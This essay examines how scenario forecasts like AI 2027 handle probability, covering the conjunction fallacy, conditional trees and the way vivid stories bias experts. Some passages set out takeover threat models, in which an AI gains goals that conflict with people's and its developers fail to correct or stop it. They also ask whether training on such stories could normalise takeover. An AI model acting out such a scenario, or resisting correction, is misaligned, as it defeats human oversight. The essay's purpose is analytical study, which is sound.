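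Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tried something similar in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI took off and how much companies and countries cooperated. Experts identified events that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. The experts then linked the twenty or so most important events to possible government policies and actions by AI companies, and the organisers wrote forecasting questions about them.

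About 20 people took part in the two-day workshop, in teams that mixed experts with experienced forecasters. One question asked for the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the front of AI development in 2030. The median forecast was 68 percent without policies on computing hardware and 51 percent with them. A reader could use these numbers to compare policies, which would be hard with a story alone. But only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus warned that new information could easily change the forecasts.

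To go with its scenario, one group also wrote a story in which terrorists use an AI model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, causing a scandal that leads to an international pause. The forecasts alone don't include this sequence of events, and the story gives no estimate of how likely it is.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has tested a different way of finding useful questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with one distant outcome and asked experts which earlier events would most change their minds about it. The outcome was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page where the public can forecast on the same questions. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI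 experts as well as skilled general forecasters.

A conditional tree is a diagram of events in which the probability of each later event depends on what happened earlier. An expert might say that a serious AI accident before 2030 would double her estimate of the risk of extinction, while a year without one would barely change it. An interviewer helps her turn the accident into a yes-or-no question that can later be settled. Forecasters then estimate how likely the accident is, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

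These three numbers show how much the answer would be worth. Suppose a forecaster gives the distant outcome a 10 percent chance. She thinks the accident has a 20 percent chance of happening, and that her estimate would rise to 30 percent if it did and fall to 5 percent if it didn't. The Brier score gives one simple measure of the benefit. Without the answer, she should expect a score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With it, she should expect

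0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08.

Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.01. A question about which company will have the best chatbot next year might move her estimate only to 11 or 9 percent, with equal probability. Knowing its answer would be worth 0.0001, a hundredth as much, even if the question is popular.

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, to judge how informative 75 questions from their interviews were. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is good evidence that asking experts what would change their minds finds better questions than choosing by popularity. But eight people is a small group, and the study measured how much they expected the answers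 to change their minds, not whether those changes would make them more accurate. A forecaster who misunderstood the connection between an accident and extinction could rate a question as highly informative and still become less accurate after learning the answer.

The study also didn't compare trees with stories. A tree can deal well with an event such as an accident if an expert already knows it matters. Kokotajlo's question about what chatbots would say might never have come up in an interview about extinction, because it has no obvious connection to the outcome. He found it while thinking about ordinary users in 2026. Someone who finds a question this way can follow the Institute's procedure and ask forecasters how much the answer would change their minds.

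## If every added detail makes a story less likely, why add detail?

Suppose a story says that the chip shortage eases in 2024 (call this A) and that excitement about AI fades in the same year (B). Every future in which both things happen is also a future in which the shortage eases, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that events A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens. This conjunction rule holds whether or not the events are related, and the two probabilities are equal only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. Almost every detail an author adds to a year-by-year narrative therefore makes the whole story less probable.

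Added detail often makes a story seem more likely to readers. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people for it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the best-known test, they described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and very bright and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second description.

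A detail is especially persuasive when it seems to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men in the survey, only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake. Most details in a year-by-year narrative are meant to explain what comes next, so the method produces the kind of text that causes this error.

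### The test on professional forecasters

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups chose from nine values, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

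The forecasters also answered a question about oil. A few months earlier, 245 students had answered one about a flood. Again, each person saw only one version of a question. The averages below are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% |
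| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% drop in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The forecasters gave the longer story about the superpowers more than three times the probability of the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than to judge how likely it is that both will happen. A break after an invasion seems fairly likely, and this raises their estimate of the probability of both.

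Some psychologists have argued that people fail the Linda test because of how they interpret its wording, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this explanation doesn't work for the diplomatic question. Nobody had mentioned an invasion to the forecasters who read only about a suspension, so they had no reason to think it meant a suspension without an invasion.

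The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have estimated too high, or the others may have estimated too low because they couldn't think of how a diplomatic break might happen. Anyone who gives 0.47 percent to an invasion and a break has to give at least 0.47 percent to a break from any cause. A detailed story can therefore be a good reason to raise an estimate of its outcome, as long as the outcome is rated at least as probable as the story.

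Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. They also found that a small change in wording can prevent many of them. In one version of the heart attack problem, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65 percent gave a higher number for the second estimate. When other students instead estimated how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25 percent made the error. The error rate fell to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. An author could similarly estimate how many of 100 futures include the chip shortage easing, how many include the excitement fading, and then how many include both.

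### The objection to *AI 2027*

Sun raised this objection with Kokotajlo in her interview for jasmi.news. She said the predictions for the next year or two may sound reasonable, but by 2027 the probabilities multiply to a very low number. She asked whether this way of writing creates an "illusion of certainty" that leads people to work on the wrong problems.

Kokotajlo agreed that added detail makes a story less likely, and he called the probability of this exact scenario "extremely small". He also told Collier that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, which is why most forecasters don't write one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, also gave the exact scenario a very small probability.

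A story with fifty claims, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has about a half-percent chance of coming true in full. Both sides accept this sort of result, so they must disagree about what it implies.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that part of the answer was to have more scenarios, so that readers see a branching tree of possible futures. Branches make the authors' uncertainty easier to see, but together they can't be more likely than the part of the story they share. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the committee's vote. If that shared part has a 1 percent chance of happening as written, two endings or twenty would have at most a 1 percent chance in total. Ten stories that diverge from the start, each with a 1 percent chance, would have a 10 percent chance in total.

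He also said he expected many similarities, "broadly speaking", between the scenario and what actually happens. This is a better defence, because a story doesn't have to be completely right to be useful.

### Mostly right

Suppose a story makes twenty independent claims, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 percent. But on average sixteen will be true, and there is a 91 percent chance that at least fourteen will be. The author can be almost certain the story contains mistakes and still reasonably expect most of it to happen.

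Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained why someone might prefer a less probable forecast. A prediction that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent can be more valuable than a prediction that it will be between 3 and 12 percent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. They suggested measuring a statement's value by multiplying how informative it would be if true by the probability that it is true. For example, a narrow forecast worth 3 points if true, with a 50 percent chance of being true, has an expected value of 1.5, while a wide forecast worth 1 point with a 90 percent chance has an expected value of 0.9.

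Each added claim can make a story more useful if readers can use each claim separately. A company planning to buy chips, for example, can learn from the story's account of the chip market even if its account of propaganda turns out to be wrong. If readers need every claim to be true, a story with twenty claims is nearly useless.

"Mostly right" is an easy standard to manipulate. An author can raise the share of correct claims by adding safe ones, such as that the United States and China will still be arguing about Taiwan. The claims that fail may also be the ones the reader cared about. Someone who says a story will be broadly right should say in advance which similarities to real events would count.

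### Claims that share a cause

The claims in a story about AI are rarely independent. In *What 2026 looks like*, the paying customers, the heavy investment, and the demand for chips all depend on AI companies continuing to make their models more useful.

Suppose there are even odds that some such trend holds. If it does, each of the twenty claims has a 95 percent chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 65 percent chance. Each claim still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the probability that all twenty are true is now

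0.5 × 0.95^20 + 0.5 × 0.65^20 ≈ 0.18.

That is about fifteen times as high as before. The shared cause also makes a bad result more likely:

| | Independent claims | Claims that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number true | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that all 20 are true | 1.2% | 18% |
| Chance that 13 or fewer are true | 9% | 29% |

Two common defences of detailed stories work against each other. The more the claims depend on a single trend, the more likely the whole story is to be right, but the less certain it is that most of it will be, because many claims will fail together if the author has misjudged the trend.

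A critic who multiplies twenty probabilities of 80 percent assumes that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the joint probability could be anywhere from zero, if exactly four claims fail in every possible future, to 80 percent, if the claims are all true or all false together. Some claims make others less likely. Strong demand for AI makes it harder for a chip shortage to ease, for instance, so a story that contains both may be less probable than the product of their probabilities.

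Kokotajlo didn't have to assume independence, because he conditioned each year on the earlier ones. But he never wrote down the resulting probabilities, so readers can't multiply them.

### Details that don't affect the conclusion

In *AI 2027*, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team wasn't confident Vance would even run. They had asked people who worked in Washington, but none of them knew, so the team went with its best guess. He advised readers not to read too much into it.

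If the conclusion is that AI might slip out of human control, it doesn't matter much whether Vance or another politician with similar views is president. A reader who wants the probability of that conclusion should leave Vance's victory out of the multiplication. If a story makes twenty independent claims that are each 80 percent likely, the whole story has a probability of about 1 percent. If only four of those claims are necessary for the conclusion, the probability that all four are true is 41 percent. If twelve are necessary, it is 7 percent.

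The author may also have included a necessary step but chosen only one of several ways it could happen. Lifland gave perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the hypothesis about the AI's goals in *AI 2027*. If the AI's goals would also conflict with people's under most of the other hypotheses, the probability of a conflict is the combined probability of all the hypotheses that lead to one. Critch made a similar point in 2021 by retelling his story about automated companies with different steps and the same ending.

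Suppose a story has five necessary steps that are independent of each other, and each step could happen in any of three independent ways, each with a 30 percent chance. The story describes one way for each step, so its probability is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 percent. But the chance that a step happens in at least one of the three ways is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent. The probability that all five steps happen in some way is therefore about 12 percent, roughly fifty times the probability of the written version.

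Whether a detail is necessary depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. China's theft of an American model matters little to the claim that AI could come to work against its makers, but a lot to the claim that an American company couldn't risk slowing down, because the theft is what puts a rival close behind. A reader can test a detail by removing it and checking whether the conclusion is still about as likely.

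Authors could misuse this distinction by dismissing every failed prediction as incidental detail. To prevent that, they would have to mark the necessary steps before anyone knows which ones came true. Kokotajlo did this on a small scale with his remark about Vance, which he made in 2025, more than three years before the election.

### Comparing one story with another

Any equally detailed alternative to *AI 2027* is improbable too. A sceptic could write a story in which AI progress slows and companies lose money over the same years, but she would also have to say who wins elections and which companies fail. If each story makes twenty independent claims, and each claim is 80 percent likely in *AI 2027* and 75 percent likely in hers, *AI 2027* is 3.6 times as probable as her story. It still has only about a 1 percent chance of being completely right.

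This comparison helps an author decide what to write, and it is close to the test Kokotajlo set himself in 2021. It also shows why it is unfair to fault a detailed story for being less probable than a one-line forecast such as "AI won't take over by 2030". A one-line forecast should be compared with its opposite, "AI will take over by 2030".

Even the most probable story can have an improbable outcome. Suppose one story of an AI takeover has a 0.5 percent chance, and 900 different stories without a takeover each have a 0.1 percent chance. The takeover story is five times as likely as any of the others, yet there is at least a 90 percent chance that no takeover happens.

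Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help people set bounds on a probability, but warned that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities was "highly misleading". One reason was the conjunction fallacy. They also argued that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a scenario can easily show a careful plan succeeding, but it tends to leave out the many ways the plan could fail because each is unlikely on its own.

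In a story where AI takes over, the AI carries out a plan. A takeover could fail to happen for many reasons. The AI might make a mistake, an engineer might notice something odd, the company might run out of money, or the AI might never want to take over at all. A reader who compares the takeover story with each of these possibilities separately could find it more convincing every time, and never add up the probabilities of the alternatives.

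### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has warned against both ignoring the conjunction rule and applying it carelessly. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he described the test on forecasters and then asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He later described the opposite mistake, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides the path to an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event almost certainly won't happen.

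In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quoted Yudkowsky's explanation of what goes wrong. His main point was that a forecaster has to condition each stage on all the earlier ones. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had considered Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, without imagining how that view would have changed after Trump got through the earlier ones.

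An invented example shows how much this can matter. A candidate must get through six stages to win. There is a 20 percent chance that he has lasting support, in which case he has a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage. Otherwise, his chance at each stage is 40 percent. Averaged over both cases, his chance of getting through any particular stage is 50 percent at the start. A forecaster who multiplies six of these 50 percent chances together gives him a 1.6 percent chance of winning.

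His actual chance is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or about 11 percent. If he has got through five stages, he almost certainly has lasting support, so his chance of getting through the sixth is 87 percent, not 50. The forecaster's estimate was right for each stage on its own, but she forgot that success in the early stages would be evidence that he would succeed in the later ones.

Someone today may doubt that AI will ever automate all of AI research. But in *AI 2027*, AI has already automated programming by the time the question comes up, so the doubter has to ask what she would believe in a world where she had already been wrong about what AI can do.

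*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how small underestimates can compound. If twenty independent steps each have a 95 percent chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is 36 percent. A forecaster who guesses 85 percent for each step gets 4 percent instead. Her argument looks better than it is because each guess is only ten points too low, and people tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable.

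The essay points out that people can make the opposite mistake when an event could happen in many ways. Suppose a disaster could have any of twenty independent causes, each with a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 33 percent. If a forecaster guesses 10 percent for each cause, she gets 88 percent. People who argue that AI will probably cause a catastrophe because it could do so in so many ways should check their estimates for this error.

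Despite Yudkowsky's warning, a long list of stages isn't a mistake in itself, and multiplying their conditional probabilities is correct. If someone has properly estimated each stage's probability given the earlier ones, a critic can't refute the result just by naming the fallacy. The critic has to say which probability is too low or which stage isn't necessary. Critics of *AI 2027* should be just as specific. Inference Magazine's reviewer was, arguing that AI would speed up research by a factor of three at most, not five.

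### Conclusions that need a long chain

The conjunction rule is a serious objection when a conclusion requires many separate steps, no other route leads to it, and success at one step doesn't make the next almost certain. The table gives the probability of completing such a chain.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
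| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A catastrophe on the schedule of *AI 2027* requires five such steps. AI has to automate AI research within a few years, and research then has to speed up a great deal. The resulting AI must have goals that conflict with people's, and its developers must fail to correct or stop it. It also has to gain enough control over the physical world to kill almost everyone by 2030. If each step has a 60 percent chance given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole chain is 8 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the probability is 59 percent. Two people who agree on the steps can therefore still disagree about the probability by a factor of seven, so counting the steps isn't enough to tell whether the danger is remote.

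The story is more likely to be wrong if it includes a date. If AI research turns out to be hard to speed up, the catastrophe can't happen by 2030, but it could still happen in 2045. So the objection is considerably stronger against "AI will take over by 2030" than against "AI could take over if companies build it this way", and evidence that the scenario moves too fast counts mainly against the first claim.

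The problem is worse for plans, because somebody has to carry out every step. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China have to make a deal, find a way to check that neither is cheating, keep to the deal for about a decade, and use the time to make AI safe. If any one of these steps fails, the plan probably fails too. A low chance of success wouldn't make it a bad plan if the alternatives were worse, but anyone deciding whether to support it still has to estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have worked.

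## Does a vivid story distort the judgement of its writers and readers?

People who spend hours with a detailed story about the future may believe more of it than the evidence supports. An author who has treated the early chapters as fact for months may start to believe them. Readers may shift their forecasts towards the story's date and plot, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A community may also prepare only for the future the story describes, or even help to bring it about.

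Psychologists have run many experiments on how imagining or explaining events affects judgement, though the best-known ones are not about AI. The worry that a vivid story could distort the judgement of a whole community is based mostly on argument rather than experiments.

### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. The instruction gave them no information about the election, so it shouldn't have affected their predictions.

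In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. Carroll thought that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

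Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same effect in 1982 with events in people's own lives. After imagining that they had won a contest or been arrested for a crime, people believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining an event can also change what people do. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

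Each of these experiments tested a single imagined outcome, usually a familiar one, whereas *AI 2027* describes a long chain of unfamiliar events. Its readers have fewer facts to check it against than Carroll's students had about the election, which could make the effect stronger. But many of them read it to find fault with it, which Carroll's students had no reason to do, and that could weaken the effect.

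### Treating the early chapters as fact

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a more general explanation. To imagine or explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. He argued that any task requiring this assumption makes them more confident in the possibility, because it changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and look for information in ways that favour that possibility over others.

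Suppose an author assumes that AI companies automate programming in March 2027. She then wonders how much faster research will go, rather than whether automation will happen at all. If a test result is good, she takes it as a sign that the companies are on schedule. She spends an afternoon working out how many chips the automated programmers would need instead of studying why companies might struggle to use them.

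Kokotajlo's procedure calls for this kind of assumption. An author who gives automation by March 2027 a 20 percent chance can properly take it as given while working out what would follow. She would be wrong to raise that chance to 40 percent after finishing the story because she had spent six months writing about it.

The writer may also have learned something while writing, in which case her estimate should change. To check, she could write down her probabilities for the main events before she starts and again when she finishes, then list what she learned that justifies each change. If the list is empty, the story has probably influenced her more than it should.

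A belief can also outlast the evidence for it. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Anderson showed people data on firefighters' attitudes to risk and their job performance. He asked some people to explain why risk-takers would make better firefighters, and others to explain why they would make worse ones. Then he told them that the data were fictional. People who had written one explanation still tended to believe in a stronger relationship than people who hadn't written any. Those who went on to explain the opposite relationship showed much less of this bias, but they still leaned towards their first explanation.

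Anderson had another group describe both possible relationships before seeing any data, and this remedy worked equally well. An author could similarly sketch two or three different futures before working out any of them in detail. Adding a second ending to *AI 2027* could make its authors reconsider the committee's vote and what followed, but it could do little to challenge the earlier events, which both endings share.

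Kokotajlo's record is fairly reassuring. His median forecast moved later while the team worked on *AI 2027*, and he publicly reversed his 2021 prediction about chatbots' personalities. But nobody knows how far his views would have moved if he had never written the stories.

### What one scenario did to expert readers

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), the transport researchers Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested scenarios on professionals giving real advice. They held workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted to know which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics.

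A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group. The experts read a detailed story about their scenario. At the workshop, they watched a video about it, discussed its implications with their group, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful if it came true. Then they answered the original questions again.

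The questions asked what the agency should do, not what it should do if this particular scenario came true. An expert shouldn't have become much more favourable to a port just because chance had put her in a group whose scenario made ports useful. But at a workshop held at an ocean port, the experts changed 288 of their 404 judgements, and the changes tended to follow the scenario:

| Group's verdict on the investment in its scenario | Judgements that changed | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
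|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |

Experts who had been most confident at the start were less easily moved. They changed about 36 percent of those judgements, compared with 71 percent overall at this workshop and 56 percent at another. Phadnis and colleagues partly explain this by noting that someone who is already certain an investment is right can't become more favourable to it.

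The workshops had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, and a morning of discussion with well-informed colleagues might change many opinions without any scenario. Some experts may also have wanted to stay consistent with the votes they had just cast in front of their group. Still, the workshops are much closer to reading *AI 2027* than imagining an election result is. The main difference is that nobody told the experts their scenario was the most likely future, whereas Kokotajlo's team called theirs a best guess. That gives readers a better reason to shift their views towards it, but might also make them shift too far.

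An experiment could measure how much the story itself affects readers' forecasts. One group would read *AI 2027* as published, and a second would read the same story with every date moved eight years later. A third group would read only a sentence saying that well-informed forecasters consider 2027 the most likely year, and a fourth would read the same sentence with 2035 instead. All four groups would be told the same amount about who made the forecast, so if the dates given by the two story groups were much further apart than those given by the two sentence groups, the story's vividness would be the likely cause.

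### What a single plot hides

Someone writing a story has to choose one length for each stage, even when very unsure about it. Inference Magazine's reviewer gave two examples from the research behind *AI 2027*. Lifland's 80 percent interval for the time AI would need to gain one of the necessary skills ran from two weeks to 18 months. For making AI programmers cheap and fast enough, it ran from one month to four years. The upper ends are about 40 and 50 times the lower ends. These ranges appear in the team's separate forecasts but not in the story.

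M. Granger Morgan and David Keith made a similar objection in 2008 to the detailed storylines that planners use to project energy use and carbon emissions. They argued that adding detail makes a storyline seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to think of other ways the same outcome could happen. The second effect could mislead even a reader who knows the exact story is improbable. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain takes risks because a Chinese rival is close behind. A reader might conclude that the danger would disappear if relations with China improved, although a company could also take those risks to beat an American competitor.

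A story can also seem more convincing because its author has simplified the world. Tešić and Hahn note that research has found people more likely to believe simple explanations. *AI 2027* has one fictional company, OpenBrain, in the lead and one main Chinese rival. Its authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and including ten companies would have made the story very hard to follow. But a reader may come to expect a race between two clear leaders without noticing that this expectation comes from the story's small number of companies.

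### Several scenarios at once

Scenario planners usually write several stories, and Paul Schoemaker suggested in *Multiple scenario development* (1993) that this can use one bias to partly offset another. People tend to be overconfident, so the ranges they give for uncertain quantities are too narrow. Vivid scenarios make unusual outcomes seem more likely, which should widen the ranges.

Schoemaker tested this on MBA students. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students forecast business quantities they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. For example, a student who first expected a margin of 8 to 12 percent might then say 5 to 15 percent. But there was no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges because they were thinking about the question a second time. Widening a range is also an improvement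 only if the original range was too narrow.

Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggested that the results might differ because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects.

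In a third result, from their own workshops, experts changed most of their judgements with no clear overall change in confidence. The experts answered the questions again after hearing how the other groups had judged the investments in their scenarios. At the port, they changed 198 of 285 judgements, while their average confidence went from 81.1 percent before the exercise to 81.4 percent after it. At a state transport department, they changed 189 of 343. An unchanged average therefore doesn't mean that the scenarios had no effect, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

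Using several scenarios did seem to affect which plans experts preferred. At a third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. They chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65 percent of the time before the exercise and 50 percent afterwards. Support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent. This may be the most useful result for AI policy, because someone who can't say which future is likely can still choose a plan that works in several of them. The researchers thought commitment might have remained popular because the poor state of American infrastructure made immediate spending seem urgent in any scenario.

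### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock found a more serious problem with multiple scenarios. In exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked political experts to imagine different ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib's summary (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should when the possibilities cover everything and don't overlap. Afterwards, the probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent on average.

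The experts had explored increasingly specific possibilities. For instance, Quebec might leave Canada, and the Atlantic provinces might then stay with Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States. Each possibility seemed plausible while they were thinking about it, and they found it hard to keep all the others in mind. They raised the probability of each new one without lowering the rest enough.

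The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but foxes who specialised in the subject suffered most from this exercise, while hedgehogs dismissed the strange possibilities. CXO Advisory's review of the book described the danger of open-mindedness as a "susceptibility to confusion".

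Probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how events turned out in two countries. People who dismiss unusual outcomes will seem accurate in a period when none occur. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if they had accepted it, the same exercise might have looked like good preparation.

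Of all these experiments, Tetlock's most resembles reading a set of branching AI scenarios. The experts knew the subject and followed chains of political events in which each step depended on the last. But they weren't writing a single most likely history, so the result applies more to adding branches to *AI 2027* than to writing *What 2026 looks like*.

Considering several stories may have another drawback, according to two experiments by Litchfield and Fan about a manager at a fast-food chain whose employees keep stealing food. Participants who wrote more than one explanation for the thefts gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to put off acting while they looked for information. But the researchers also found signs of a competing effect, in which people who have several good explanations feel they don't need more data. Someone who has read five AI scenarios could similarly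 feel that she has covered the possibilities, even if all five share the same mistake.

### Does *AI 2027* make its future seem certain?

According to Sun's summary of the debate over *AI 2027* for jasmi.news, the LessWrong user titotal argued that it created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors he saw in the team's model. Other critics thought it obscured how much influence people have and used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable.

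Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, was one of them. Inference Magazine's reviewer quoted her complaint that the authors were "trying to make scary outcomes seem unavoidable" and obscuring their main assumptions and the points at which people could act.

The scenario's introduction calls the story "one of many possible futures" and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, so it doesn't support the charge that the team meant to present one inevitable future. The story also has an obvious decision point, the committee's vote, with a much better outcome if the vote goes the other way. Huang's complaint about assumptions is harder to dismiss, because someone who reads only the story won't learn how uncertain they are, even though the team published them. And since a small committee makes the one decision that splits the plot, readers could easily overlook what voters,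 customers, employees or other governments might have done earlier.

Another early reader liked the scenario but thought its two endings came across as a rhetorical device, warning people that they would get the bad one unless they changed their behaviour. He believed the authors didn't intend this. He wanted a third scenario about a different kind of concern, because with only two endings readers tend to pick a side instead of working out for themselves what would happen next. For example, AI might stay under its makers' control while a few people use it to take power. Such a story would test more of the authors' assumptions than another ending to the same race.

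Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the most common misunderstanding was to overestimate the team's confidence in the scenario, but that most people didn't seem to make this mistake. This was his impression of the response, and people who discuss a scenario with its author have probably read the introduction and footnotes, while those who saw only a headline containing the year 2027 may not have.

As a partial remedy, Sun wished the site had a live sidebar showing each new piece of information that changed the authors' thinking. A story keeps its original date while its authors' forecasts change, so a new reader in 2026 could still anchor on a year the authors had already moved away from. A list of changes would at least give that reader a second date to start from.

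### Could the warning help to cause the disaster?

Huang also argued that the authors made a future they didn't want more likely by the way they presented it. An arms race is the clearest case, because it depends on what each side believes about the other. Inference Magazine's reviewer wasn't convinced that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, but accepted that a race could start just because people thought it might. If a story convinces officials in Washington that China is only months behind and that the winner takes everything, they have a reason to go faster.

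The reviewer compared this with an argument Bertrand Russell made after the first nuclear weapons. Russell wrote that the United States should threaten war, or even start one, before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, so that a world government could prevent anyone else from building nuclear weapons. The reviewer thought that following this advice would have caused enormous suffering, and that similar stories about AI would only increase the danger. A frightening forecast can lead to dangerous policies. But Russell was recommending a course of action, whereas in *AI 2027* the decision to race ends with almost everyone dead.

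Sun raised two other ways a story could cause the events it describes. People in the technology industry sometimes read dystopian fiction and decide to build what it depicts. Companies also train their models on text that includes stories about AI. She wondered whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had behaved strangely because it was trained on fiction about strange chatbots, and whether a model trained on *AI 2027* might come to treat takeover as normal behaviour for an AI.

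Kokotajlo wasn't very worried that an AI would learn to take over from a story in its training data. If a story could have that effect, he said, then the AI's makers had built it badly, and something else would probably go wrong even if they removed the story. He compared it to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board. This is good advice for an AI company, but it doesn't show that the story is harmless. If companies do use badly built systems, even a small influence from the story could matter.

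He took the effect on companies' behaviour much more seriously, saying it "does keep me up at night a bit". He expected AI companies to use *AI 2027* in presentations to investors, and to cite it when arguing that competition from China or from a careless rival forced them to cut corners on safety.

His first defence was that the companies already wanted to move fast and would have found another excuse, so he didn't think the scenario made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. That may be true of the companies' leaders. But the investors and officials they need to persuade may be more impressed by a warning from a former OpenAI employee who is worried about the technology than by a company's own sales pitch.

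His second defence was that the benefits far outweighed the risk, because people need to know where AI is heading to steer away from the dangers. He said it would be silly to warn passengers that their bus was heading for a cliff but forbid them to talk about it in case the driver accelerated. The comparison assumes that the passengers can influence the driver. If the public and governments have little control over AI companies, and the companies mainly learn from the story that they could win a race, publishing it could do more harm than good.

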